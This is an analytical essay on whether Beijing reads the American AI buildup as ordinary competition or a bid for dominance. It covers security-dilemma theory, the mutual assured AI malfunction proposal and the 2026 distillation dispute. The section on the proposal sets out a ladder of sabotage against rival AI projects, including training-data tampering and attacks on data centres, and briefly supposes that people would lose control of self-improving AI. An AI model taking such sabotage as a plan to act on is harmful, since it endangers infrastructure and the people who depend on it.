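# How Beijing reads the American AI buildup: competition or a bid for dominance

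## The American buildup, the security dilemma and the proposal for mutual restraint

Since 2022 the United States has subsidised chip factories, encouraged the building of very large data centres, pushed its armed forces to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and restricted China's access to advanced chips. American officials generally present these steps as competitiveness measures, meant to strengthen a country's economy or armed forces without removing its rivals' ability to defend themselves. The steps could also be part of a dominance bid, an attempt to gain an AI lead so large that rivals could no longer protect themselves. The same factory, drone programme or chip rule can serve either purpose, so the Chinese leadership has to guess which one the United States intends.

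If Beijing mistakes ordinary American competition for a bid for dominance, it may arm or retaliate against a threat that does not exist. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may find out too late to respond. Outside observers disagree about whether Washington is seeking dominance or only competing, and some think Chinese policy would look much the same whatever Washington did.

The main American measures since 2022 are:

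- August 9, 2022: President Biden signs the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories on American soil.
- October 7, 2022: the Commerce Department restricts exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them.
- January 21, 2025: OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI data centres.
- July 23, 2025: the White House publishes its AI Action Plan, under the title *Winning the Race*.
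- November 24, 2025: President Trump orders the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to apply AI to scientific research.
- January 2026: the Pentagon issues a strategy for spreading AI through combat, intelligence and administrative work.
- November 19, 2026: a rule takes effect that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

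*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kot, 2025), collects widely differing reactions to the October 2022 controls. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said they targeted China's military capacity and that Washington was not seeking to decouple the two economies. The analyst Gregory Allen thought the rules would "choke off China's access to the future of AI". A semiconductor expert told the *New York Times* that five years earlier such rules would have looked like an act of war.

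### The security dilemma

Many scholars analyse relations between the United States and China using the idea of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Herz (1950) gave the classic statement of the idea in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Herz began with groups that live side by side under no common authority. Each group has reason to fear attack, so it gathers power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, they all keep gathering power, even if none of them wants conquest.

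Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why, given the dilemma, states are not at war all the time. Part of his answer was that the dilemma varies in strength, and he traced much of the variation to two conditions. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The second is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a defensive or competitive measure from an offensive one. Jervis combined these conditions to describe four possible worlds.

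| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive measures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States that want only safety arm as aggressors do, and striking first pays. | The dilemma persists, but states can often find levels of arms that leave all of them safe. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression remains possible. Preparations for it give warning. | Doubly stable. |

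Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, because its leaders believed in quick offensive victories and saw little difference between arming to attack and arming to defend. He placed most of history in the top right cell, where intentions are hard to read but defence is strong enough to limit the consequences.

AI belongs in the top row, for reasons given below. Its column depends on whether an early lead in AI will last. If a lead compounds, so that the leader stays ahead and can disarm its rivals, offence has the advantage and fear is reasonable. If AI spreads through economies over many years and followers catch up, a rival's lead is unpleasant but survivable.

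The forecast also affects how long a government can safely wait for better evidence. Jervis considered the fear of being exploited the strongest driver of the security dilemma, and illustrated it with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, as an island, could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself before responding. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would already have been in grave danger by then, so it reacted to every disturbance on the Continent. A Chinese leadership that expects slow progress in AI can wait as Britain did, but one that expects a sudden and permanent American lead is closer to Austria's position and will treat weaker signs as alarming.

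Even accurate knowledge of American intentions might not be enough to reassure Beijing. Governments cannot bind their successors, so one president's sincere promise does not settle what the next will do with the same data centres. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, described a "deep" form of the dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, shifts in relative power or their own demanding standards of security make safety unattainable. Reassurance can do little in such a case because mistrust is not the main obstacle.

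### Spirals and deterrence

A spiral is a series of measures and countermeasures in which each side takes the other's reaction as proof of hostility. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera uses the word more broadly, for any self-reinforcing conflict, and counts the security dilemma as one of three causes.

Jervis illustrates the reasoning behind spirals with the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. Senator Tom Connally concluded that no nation without aggressive plans had cause to fear it. Acheson agreed, adding that any country which felt targeted should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." On this reasoning, Soviet alarm could only be evidence of guilt rather than fear. If Washington believes its chip controls are obviously defensive, it can likewise read Chinese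 countermeasures as evidence of aggressive plans, and Beijing can make the same mistake about American reactions to its own military programmes.

Whether firmness or conciliation works better depends on what the other side wants. The 2017 MIT OpenCourseWare teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* describes two opposed accounts of conflict, drawn from a 1976 book by Jervis. In the spiral model, one state punishes another to improve its behaviour, but the target becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, and the punisher concludes that it was too mild. In the deterrence model, conflict grows out of concessions, because the state that receives them infers weakness, demands more, and ignores the final warning.

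The handout treats the choice between the deterrence and spiral models as an empirical question. Threats are safer against a state that knows it is an aggressor, because it is only testing whether anyone has noticed. They are more dangerous against a state that believes its claims are legitimate, even if it is wrong. Concessions are riskier when the state receiving them is strong and when they increase its power to take more. Computing power plausibly does this, which helps explain why an American official who holds the deterrence model would object to selling advanced chips to China. An official who holds the spiral model would expect a refusal to sell them to confirm the fears that drive Chinese rearmament. Jervis paid close attention to spirals but thought a sympathetic reading of an adversary could be unwise, as when British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and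 legitimate grievances.

### Why AI measures are hard to tell apart

In older arms races, the argument over distinguishability was about whether offensive weapons could be told apart from defensive ones. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars agreed on little, but most accepted that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker, and fortifications could not be moved into a neighbour's territory. With AI, the first question is whether the technology is a weapon at all. A chip has little military use by itself, and it may end up in a guided missile or in a data centre that runs a customer service chatbot.

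Kot calls this problem dual-use distinguishability, meaning how easily a state can tell a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, a state with aggressive plans can pass them off as commercial, and a state without such plans cannot prove it has none. Kot looks for the causes in the technology, the firms that hold it and the country where those firms operate.

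Kot's account of the technology relies on a framework by Alan Hickey, a geopolitics analyst at OpenAI. Data, algorithms and computing power serve both civilian and military models, and more capable general models move more easily between different kinds of tasks. Counting a country's chips therefore helps an observer judge what it could do, but reveals very little about what it plans. But capability alone does not produce alarm. Kot points out that Taiwan's long dominance in advanced chip production has troubled Washington much less than China's recent progress has.

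A foreign government's judgement also depends on who holds the technology. It will look at a firm's defence contracts, its owners, its executives' careers and the state's power over it. If most firms seem doubtful, suspicion spreads to the whole country. Kot proposes two tests for a country, which are how closely its civilian and military industries are interwoven and how far private business is subordinate to the state. The thesis applies them to Washington's view of China. As the Chinese leadership drew companies and the military closer together, American officials lost confidence that they could separate harmless buyers from dangerous ones, and moved from restricting particular users towards restricting the country.

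Kot does not study how Beijing reads Washington, and one case is weak support for a general theory. Still, the same two tests give a mixed result when applied to China's view of the United States. On the first, the United States should look alarming because its civilian and military industries are closely connected. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and AI companies that once refused defence work now increasingly take it. Kot cites scholarship that finds the American system of security-related technology larger and more mature than China's, and reports that China has regarded it since the late 1990s as both a threat and a model. On the second test, the United States should look less alarming, because private shareholders control most large American firms and the government has fewer ways to direct them. The test does not show how much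 weight Chinese officials give that difference.

Export controls are even harder to classify as defensive or offensive. They can be seen as defensive because they keep a valuable technology from a rival, or as offensive because they damage the rival's ability to build its own industry. Kot finds no agreement among scholars on what offence and defence mean in economic matters.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

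Mutual restraint is an arrangement, agreed or enforced by threat, in which both powers keep competing but refrain from a bid for dominance. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a version that rests on threat. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, combined three policies: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

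Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about deterrence concerns superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think a state that alone possessed it could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, for instance by building missile defences good enough to cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or by finding their submarines and mobile launchers. The fast way to build it would be to let AI systems carry out AI research and improve their own successors, but they think people would probably lose control of that process. A rival state therefore has reason to stop the project before completion, because it would face a state that can dictate terms if the project succeeds and an AI that nobody controls if it fails.

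The means form a ladder:

1. espionage against AI developers
2. covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities

*Superintelligence Strategy* doubts that anyone could protect an AI project against sabotage. It argues that data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal insiders would still get in. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and holds that the AI powers are already in it. Critics dispute both that claim and what would justify sabotage.

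In Jervis's terms, the proposal tries to remove the advantage that offence has in AI. Jervis argued that nuclear weapons have the same effect as a strong defence, even though no defence against them exists, because the attacker will be destroyed in turn. MAIM would work in a similar way, by making a bid for dominance futile before it yields any benefit. As in nuclear strategy, safety would depend on both sides being vulnerable, so a state that protected itself would threaten the other. The superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 for this reason. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly advise states to agree not to fortify their data centres. They also recommend building them far from cities, stating openly which acts would bring which response, and allowing inspections that distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services. They suggest that AI systems might one day carry out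 the inspections and report only whether a site complies, without revealing code.

Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips roughly as they track enriched uranium, using licences, on-site checks and chips that can report their location. They would also guard the files that contain the most dangerous models. The proposal does not call for making American laboratories secure against Chinese spies, on the grounds that this would take years and drive out the many Chinese researchers on whom American companies depend.

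To keep the United States competitive, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends much of what the country is now doing. It calls for subsidised chip factories at home, because nearly all high-end AI chips come from Taiwan and a Chinese invasion would cut off the supply. It also recommends a drone supply that does not depend on Chinese parts, AI in military command with human approval for serious or escalatory attacks, AI systems for offensive hacking, and easier immigration for AI scientists. The paper presents these as outlets for rivalry, arguing that superpowers can compete over chips and drones "rather than try to be the only state with capable AIs".

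The paper recommends punishing bids for dominance with sabotage, but it also recommends measures that may look like parts of such a bid. It predicts that national power will depend on how many AI chips a country has, and domestic factories increase that number. It also notes that even a state with a superintelligent design for missile defence would need factories to build it, so ordinary industrial strength would determine how quickly a technical lead became a military one. The paper describes offensive hacking as a sensible military investment, as the preferred tool for disabling a rival's project and, in its extreme form, as a "superweapon" that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A Chinese planner who accepted every premise of the proposal would still have grounds to worry about its advice on competition.

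Hendrycks and colleagues identify one project that they think would cross the line from competition to a bid for dominance. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues picture it as a desert compound, visible to satellites, whose declared purpose is strategic monopoly. They predict that China would act against it rather than wait to accept American terms. Most of the measures in the dated list fall between such a project and ordinary industrial construction.

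### How much a measure should change a belief

An observer in Beijing who cannot see American intentions can still ask how far each new measure should shift an existing belief about them. Probability theory has a rule for this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability, before the new evidence, that Washington is making a dominance bid, divided by the probability that it is not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the measure if there is a bid, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is only competition. Evidence is diagnostic when this ratio is far from 1. If the ratio is near 1, the measure was about equally likely either way, so seeing it barely changes the odds.

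The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of what anyone in Beijing thinks. Each row starts from the same 30% belief that the buildup is a bid for dominance, or odds of 30 to 70 (about 0.43).

| New evidence | Probability if there is a dominance bid | Probability if there is only competition | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factory subsidy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | about 33% |
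| A new chip restriction | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | about 46% |
| A verified act of restraint | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | about 10% |

For the factory subsidy, the odds are 0.43 × 1.125, or about 0.48, which is a probability of roughly 33% (0.48 / 1.48). The subsidy hardly changes the belief because a merely competitive United States would very probably have paid it too. The restriction changes it more because, on these numbers, a competitive United States would have imposed it less than half the time. Restraint changes it most because a state bent on dominance would seldom accept it.

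Statesmen reasoned this way long before anyone formalized it. Jervis noted that governments pay special attention to acts that a satisfied state would have no reason to take. A railway towards a border, for example, causes more alarm if it has no commercial value. When Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain in January 1939 that German rearmament was defensive, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what the further arms were for. Jervis also warned that such inferences often go wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look to others and so misjudge what a frightened state would do.

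Observers can reach different conclusions because they start from different beliefs or assign different likelihoods to the same events. An observer who starts at 70% and accepts every likelihood in the table will move to about 82% after the chip restriction and will still be at about 37% after the act of restraint. Someone persuaded that the controls are aimed at the Chinese military might put the chance of seeing them under plain competition at 0.8 instead of 0.45. The restriction would then be no stronger evidence for that person than the factory was.

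The measures in a long list are not separate pieces of evidence. A government that has decided to compete hard in AI will tend to subsidise factories, support data centres and modernise its forces together, so the later items add less than the first. An analyst who treats each item as separate evidence will become too suspicious. Counted that way, seven items as weak as the factory subsidy would raise a 30% belief to about 49%.

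The likelihoods are the weak point in any such exercise because people have to infer them from ambiguous conduct. Jervis concluded in his 2001 essay on the Cold War that behaviour alone rarely shows whether a security dilemma is at work, since the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba at first look defensive. They look offensive given that he wanted them partly to press the West over Berlin, but defensive again if his purpose in Berlin was to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Soviet records allowed historians to argue about this in detail, but they still did not agree.

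## The view that the United States is seeking AI dominance

Chinese ministries, state media and nationalist commentators often accuse the United States of trying to dominate AI. They make the case piecemeal, in press statements and editorials, but the pieces add up to one argument:

1. American leaders say that they want dominance.
2. They deny China the chips and tools for advanced AI while building up their own supply.
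3. They press other countries to join in the denial.
4. They have extended it from chips to AI models and to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.
5. Measures this broad go beyond what a country needs to stay ahead in open competition, so the aim must be a permanent gap.

### American statements about dominance

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation from President Trump, who calls it a national security imperative "to achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Trump's phrase covers technology in general, but senior officials write specifically about AI in the plan's introduction, which CNAS, a Washington think tank, reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025). They write that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and that whoever has the largest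 AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The Hill, a Washington newspaper, reported that this mindset ran through the administration's AI policy.

Chinese writers soon used the same word. Twelve days after the plan came out, Zhang (2025) wrote in the state newspaper China Daily that some nations wanted to weaponize AI "for geopolitical dominance" (*Use AI for global prosperity, not for dominance*). Zhang did not name the United States in that sentence, and senior Chinese figures tend to be just as indirect. In June 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). The following month, Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference that AI development "should not be a solo performance by any single country" (Associated Press, in Fortune,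 2026).

### Denial of chips, tools and access

American actions support this view more strongly than American slogans do. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes how American controls came to cover chip design, chip fabrication, software tools, high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) and the training of models. Biden administration officials called their approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies. The Fudan author objects that the controls kept expanding until they targeted "the entire process by which China's frontier AI capability is generated". The author sees a further shift in Trump's second term, from restricting China's access to competing for dominance over the global AI ecosystem.

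The Action Plan advises the government to encourage allies to adopt American controls, and to use tariffs and other pressure on those that sell China products that American companies are barred from selling it. The chip rule of November 2026 also applies to Chinese companies that rent computing power overseas.

People who hold the dominance view cite the breadth of these measures as evidence. They argue that a ban on selling chips to missile laboratories could be self-defence, but controls on every stage of production also affect Chinese hospitals and search engines, and would keep China from catching up if they worked fully. They also see the subsidies for American factories and data centres as part of the same policy, because each new American data centre widens the gap more if China cannot build an equivalent.

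### Hegemony, containment and overstretched security

Chinese officials use a small set of terms to describe American policy. "Hegemony" (*baquan*) means dominating other countries by force or pressure, and in their usage it is always a criticism. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the American and Chinese governments declared that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region. "Containment" refers to attempts to hold back China's rise in general. "Overstretching" national security means citing security to justify restrictions that have little to do with it.

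The terms imply different things about American aims. "Hegemony" comes closest to meaning a bid for dominance, but it is broader, since a government could act hegemonically just to protect its companies' profits. The charge of overstretching implies almost the opposite, because an official who calls a security concern a pretext for suppressing competitors is describing protectionism, which is unpleasant for China but leaves it able to defend itself.

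### The dispute over distillation

In 2026 the two governments argued for months over distillation, or training one AI model on another model's outputs. Developers widely use the technique, often to make a smaller and cheaper version of a large model. American officials object when developers do it covertly and on a large scale with models whose owners forbid it.

AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) describes how the dispute grew. In February the American company Anthropic said it had linked more than 3.4 million interactions with its Claude models to a campaign by Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, that relied on hundreds of fraudulent accounts. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with strong coding abilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, then said the government had information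 that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips and had used such systems in Thailand.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened financial sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts foreign companies' access to American technology. "Open source is not open season on American IP," he wrote. Moonshot replied that K3's performance came from its own changes to the model's architecture.

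China's commerce ministry answered on July 27. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), from the state news agency, translates the central charge as "a typical form of AI hegemony". The original, China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部新闻发言人就美宣称拟对中国人工智能企业开展调查并实施制裁答记者问* (2026), has 人工智能霸权主义, literally "AI hegemonism". The ministry's spokesperson made several points in defence of the companies:

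- Chinese and American models had come out very close together, and some Chinese models already led in capability.
- Many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.
- Nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models.

The point about timing is weak because a developer can train on another model's outputs late in a project. The charge of double standards also leaves out part of the American complaint, because Chinese companies publish many of their models for others to use, while Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude. The start-ups' appeal does show that American business was divided, but that division makes a single American plan to dominate AI somewhat less plausible.

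On September 8 the NSA, CISA and FBI broadened the accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation was at the core of these companies' development strategy, that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, and that it threatened "U.S. technological leadership".

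The Chinese commerce ministry's reply the next day is the fullest official statement of the dominance view. In *商务部新闻发言人就美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson accused Washington of using state power to preserve "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power. The spokesperson said that the fight against distillation was a cover for monopoly, and that the security agencies had tied the interests of a few companies to national security. The spokesperson also said that American policy would let only America win, rather than let humanity win together. Xinhua's English report of the statement, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), kept the charge of hegemony but left out the line about only America winning.

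Distillation matters to the dominance argument because it helps followers catch up. The American agencies wrote that it significantly shortens development and cuts its cost. A Chinese official who believes that chip controls are meant to slow China down can see a ban on distillation as an attempt to close one of the remaining ways around them. But a country that was only competing would also try to stop rivals from copying its companies' products. The American threats are therefore stronger evidence of a bid for dominance if the accusations are false, and someone who believes Moonshot's denial has more reason to suspect a pretext.

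The sanctions that followed in October concerned a different matter, the theft of Google's AI trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that on October 19 the State Department sanctioned five companies and investment entities connected to Linwei Ding, whom an American jury had convicted of the theft earlier in the year. The targets included a company Ding had founded in Shanghai and entities linked to a venture capital firm that had given it seed money. Because these sanctions followed a criminal conviction, they are weak evidence that the United States is seeking dominance.

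The next day the commerce ministry responded mainly to another American measure, an order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson as calling the order "a typical act of overstretching the concept of national security". The spokesperson then condemned the sanctions as malicious and urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' new AI dialogue. In July the ministry had used the word "hegemony" about sanctions that were only threatened. In October, with sanctions in force, it chose a milder term, and "hegemony" does not appear in Xinhua's English report. Xi had visited the United States in between, so the ministry may have been adjusting its language to diplomacy as well as to American conduct.

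### Victor Gao and other unofficial voices

Commentators outside government go further than the ministries. In September 2026, Victor Gao told the Penang Peace Dialogue in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) quotes the remark from the South China Morning Post. Gao accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and suggested that China's control of rare earths could limit Washington's ability to turn AI advances into military power. He added that open-source Chinese models would help challenge American dominance.

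Gao is vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, and often defends Chinese policy to foreign audiences. Gao holds no government post that would make such a remark a commitment, so it is not an authoritative source, meaning a text that speaks for the leadership. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, who does speak for the government, took a softer line a few weeks later. In a *Newsweek* interview summarised in ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026), Xie called for "a race of catching up with one another" and described AI as a possible new frontier for cooperation.

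Some Chinese scholars see the stakes much as Gao does. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reports an academic's warning that China must overhaul its innovation system or risk a decline in power that could even shift leverage over Taiwan. This warning is closer to a fear that the United States is seeking dominance than anything in the commerce ministry's statements. The ministry complains of monopoly and suppression but does not predict that China will become unable to defend itself.

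Chinese hawks can also quote American ones. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a former White House staff member called on Washington to consider military strikes to stop China from being first to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work. Neither the former staff member nor Gao can commit their country to a policy, but such remarks are easy to quote abroad as if they were policy.

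### Whether the language shows a plan

American politicians have domestic reasons to talk about dominance. Trump set up a National Energy Dominance Council to promote American oil, gas and other energy, and few people took its name to mean that other countries would be left defenceless. The day after the Action Plan appeared, the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a promotional piece aimed at voters and investors. It promises "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance" and quotes admiring technology executives, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who names Trump as America's unique advantage.

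Officials also use the word loosely. In a statement the White House (2025) released with the plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that America "must continue to be the dominant force" in AI. "Continue" implies that the United States was already dominant in 2025, when China could plainly still protect itself, so Rubio seems to have meant an ordinary lead. Trump's "unquestioned and unchallenged" is harder to explain this way, because a country whose rivals cannot challenge it has more than a large market share. The phrase also opens a government-wide strategy, so it carries more weight than a remark at a rally.

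The slogans alone are weak evidence that the United States wants a decisive lead, because this administration would probably have promised dominance even if it wanted only a commercial one. China's commerce ministry seems to rely on them little, since neither its July statement nor its September one quotes the Action Plan. Both statements are based on what American officials had done or threatened to do.

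Defenders of the dominance view can reply that Beijing does not need to decide what Trump meant. When a rival's words are hostile and nobody can verify its aims, a prudent government prepares for what the rival could do. American data centres and chip supplies will still be there after today's politicians leave office. This reply is strongest if China's leaders expect the United States to gain a sudden and lasting lead.

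However, judging the United States by its capabilities justifies precautions without showing its intentions. The same reasoning would let American officials treat Gao's remark, together with China's hold on rare earths, as preparation for a Chinese bid for dominance. And if some Chinese models already lead, as the commerce ministry said in July, the United States was not close to an unchallengeable position in 2026, whatever its leaders hoped for.

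Some versions of the dominance view treat almost anything Washington does as confirmation. In September 2026, Americans were arguing about whether to slow AI development. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of a Global Times article, cites Chinese experts who held that both camps wanted to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony. If speeding up and slowing down both count as signs of the same hostile aim, an American offer of restraint would count as one too.

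## The view that the United States is competing rather than seeking to dominate

Many Chinese experts explain the American buildup without supposing a plan to leave China defenceless. Few of them think it is benign. Most say that Washington wants to contain China or stay ahead of it, but they differ from the dominance view over what drives American policy, whether it can succeed, or how far the two governments can limit the danger. Their arguments fall into three strands:

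- Ordinary rivalry: American policy comes from great-power competition, company profits, industrial weakness at home and electoral politics.
- Hegemony out of reach: Washington wants hegemony but lacks the means to get it.
- Bounded rivalry: competition is real, but the two governments can limit it and should talk about shared risks.

One scholar can hold several of these views. In a single interview, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gives an account of widening American controls that supports the dominance view, describes the commercial and political motives behind American policy, and favours limited cooperation.

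### Ordinary rivalry

Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, regards the CHIPS Act as an imitation of Chinese policy. He argues in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (2026) that great powers copy methods that have worked for their rivals. As China caught up in digital technology, the Biden administration borrowed the Chinese practice of combining state support with market incentives and subsidised chip companies. On this account, the subsidies are a sign that Washington worries about falling behind.

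Yan condemns Trump's second-term trade tactics as "gangster-style extortion" but attributes them to the large power gap between the two countries, which makes such methods seem safe. Yan expects that by 2035 the gap will have narrowed and Washington will have returned to managed economic competition. The arms race may be intense, but Yan thinks war is unlikely because rivals of similar strength adopt similar strategies and understand each other better. Yan also expects both governments to compete for dominance in cyberspace while they work out rules for cyber operations and AI. The forecast is based on trends in national power, so it would fail if AI gave one country a sudden lead, the outcome that most worries proponents of the dominance view.

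Two contributors to a Tsinghua collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), also see similar motives on both sides. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University describes both the American focus on ever more capable models and China's preference for spreading AI through the economy as "rational strategic choices" about an uncertain technology. Qi Haotian writes that rivalry in military AI is "not simply" a security dilemma, because each country hopes to use the technology to change the status quo in its own favour, and that they could "win the race but lose security". On Qi's account, the two countries would find it harder to reassure each other than states in a classic security dilemma, which want only safety and could in principle do so.

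Other experts emphasise the role of private investment. In Caixin's *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), Luo Zhiheng, chief economist at the brokerage Yuekai Securities, argues that American AI is driven by private investors, who care about revenue and company valuations. Cai cites Stanford's AI Index, which put American private investment in AI in 2025 at about 23 times China's, but notes that this comparison omits Chinese government money. Both also think the United States is making up for weaknesses. Luo says the country's diminished manufacturing sector limits the use of AI in the physical economy, and Cai describes American work on data centres, power grids and industrial AI as catching up.

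Cai spends much of the interview on disagreements within the United States. Nvidia wants to keep selling China less advanced chips, because a ban would cost it revenue and speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Anthropic supports strict chip controls, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has argued against banning Chinese models. The Pentagon plans for worst cases, the Commerce Department weighs security against American companies' markets, and the State Department considers whether allies will follow. Cai thinks policy in Trump's second term shows more "commercial and political transactionalism" than Biden's did.

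Cai thinks domestic politics also matters, because talk of a China threat helps people win local arguments. Opponents of a data centre in Utah were accused, without evidence, of links to China. Cai thinks the accusations hid an ordinary conflict over who would bear the project's costs.

These divisions make a single coordinated plan less likely, but they do not rule out a bid for dominance. Cai finds broad agreement in Washington that China is the main competitor in AI, with disagreement only over how to compete and what to give up to do so. Companies competing for profit could also give their government a decisive lead that no official had planned. The commercial explanation most weakens the case for a dominance bid based on data centres, since profit-seeking companies would have built many of them anyway. It explains chip controls less well, because they reduce American companies' sales.

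Wu Xinbo, dean of Fudan's Institute of International Studies, thinks American policy has changed in response to Chinese strength. Four days after attending the state banquet for Trump in Beijing in May 2026, Wu (2026) said in *‘China-US relations are moving toward a more stable new phase’* that Chinese countermeasures had forced Washington into a truce in October 2025. He said the Trump administration had since realised that the relationship "is not a zero-sum game". Wu still named domestic politics and a "hegemonic mindset" as the two main influences on American policy towards China. A government set on dominance might also pause when it met strong resistance, so the truce does not show that American aims have changed.

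### Hegemony out of reach

In *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a government think tank in Beijing, accepts that the United States is using the Energy Department's AI programme to "solidify its dominance in AI". But Li argues that the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project "just doesn't fit". The wartime project concentrated resources on specific problems in physics and engineering, whereas AI advances through constant changes in data, algorithms and computing power. Talent and capital also cross borders, and Li writes that "no country can monopolize technology anymore".

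Li also doubts that Washington can carry out the programme. Trump has cut federal research funding and has limited time left in office. The American power grid is ageing, and the plan requires agencies, laboratories, universities and technology companies to share data and intellectual property that they would rather keep to themselves.

Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Fudan's AI governance centre disagreed about the comparison a few weeks later. In *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, they called the Genesis Mission a nationwide mobilisation "comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project". The comparison matters for mutual restraint because Hendrycks and colleagues used a Manhattan-style project as their example of a bid that China would act against. But the Fudan team was comparing scale and organisation, and a country can mobilise on that scale without aiming to disarm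 its rivals.

Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, comes closer to describing a bid for dominance, but he predicts that it will disappoint. In *China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay, he compares American AI developers to Daoists seeking immortality. He writes that they expect a general model to suddenly surpass human experts and then keep improving itself, and that Americans hope to win the contest with China by getting there first. Chinese companies, by contrast, mostly sell AI tools to customers such as mines, ports and hospitals.

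Di suspects that the sudden leap may never come. Di thinks the American boom resembles the internet bubble of 1999 and will probably burst during China's 2026–2030 planning period. Free Chinese models are attracting developers elsewhere, which prevents American companies from gaining the monopoly they hope for. Di compares this to Mao's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", and urges Beijing to win over third countries with subsidies and diplomatic pressure, "even at a loss if necessary".

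Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, makes a similar argument in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*. Xue expects the winners of the AI era to be those who combine the technology with infrastructure, institutions and social trust, which implies that building the best model would not be enough for a country to win.

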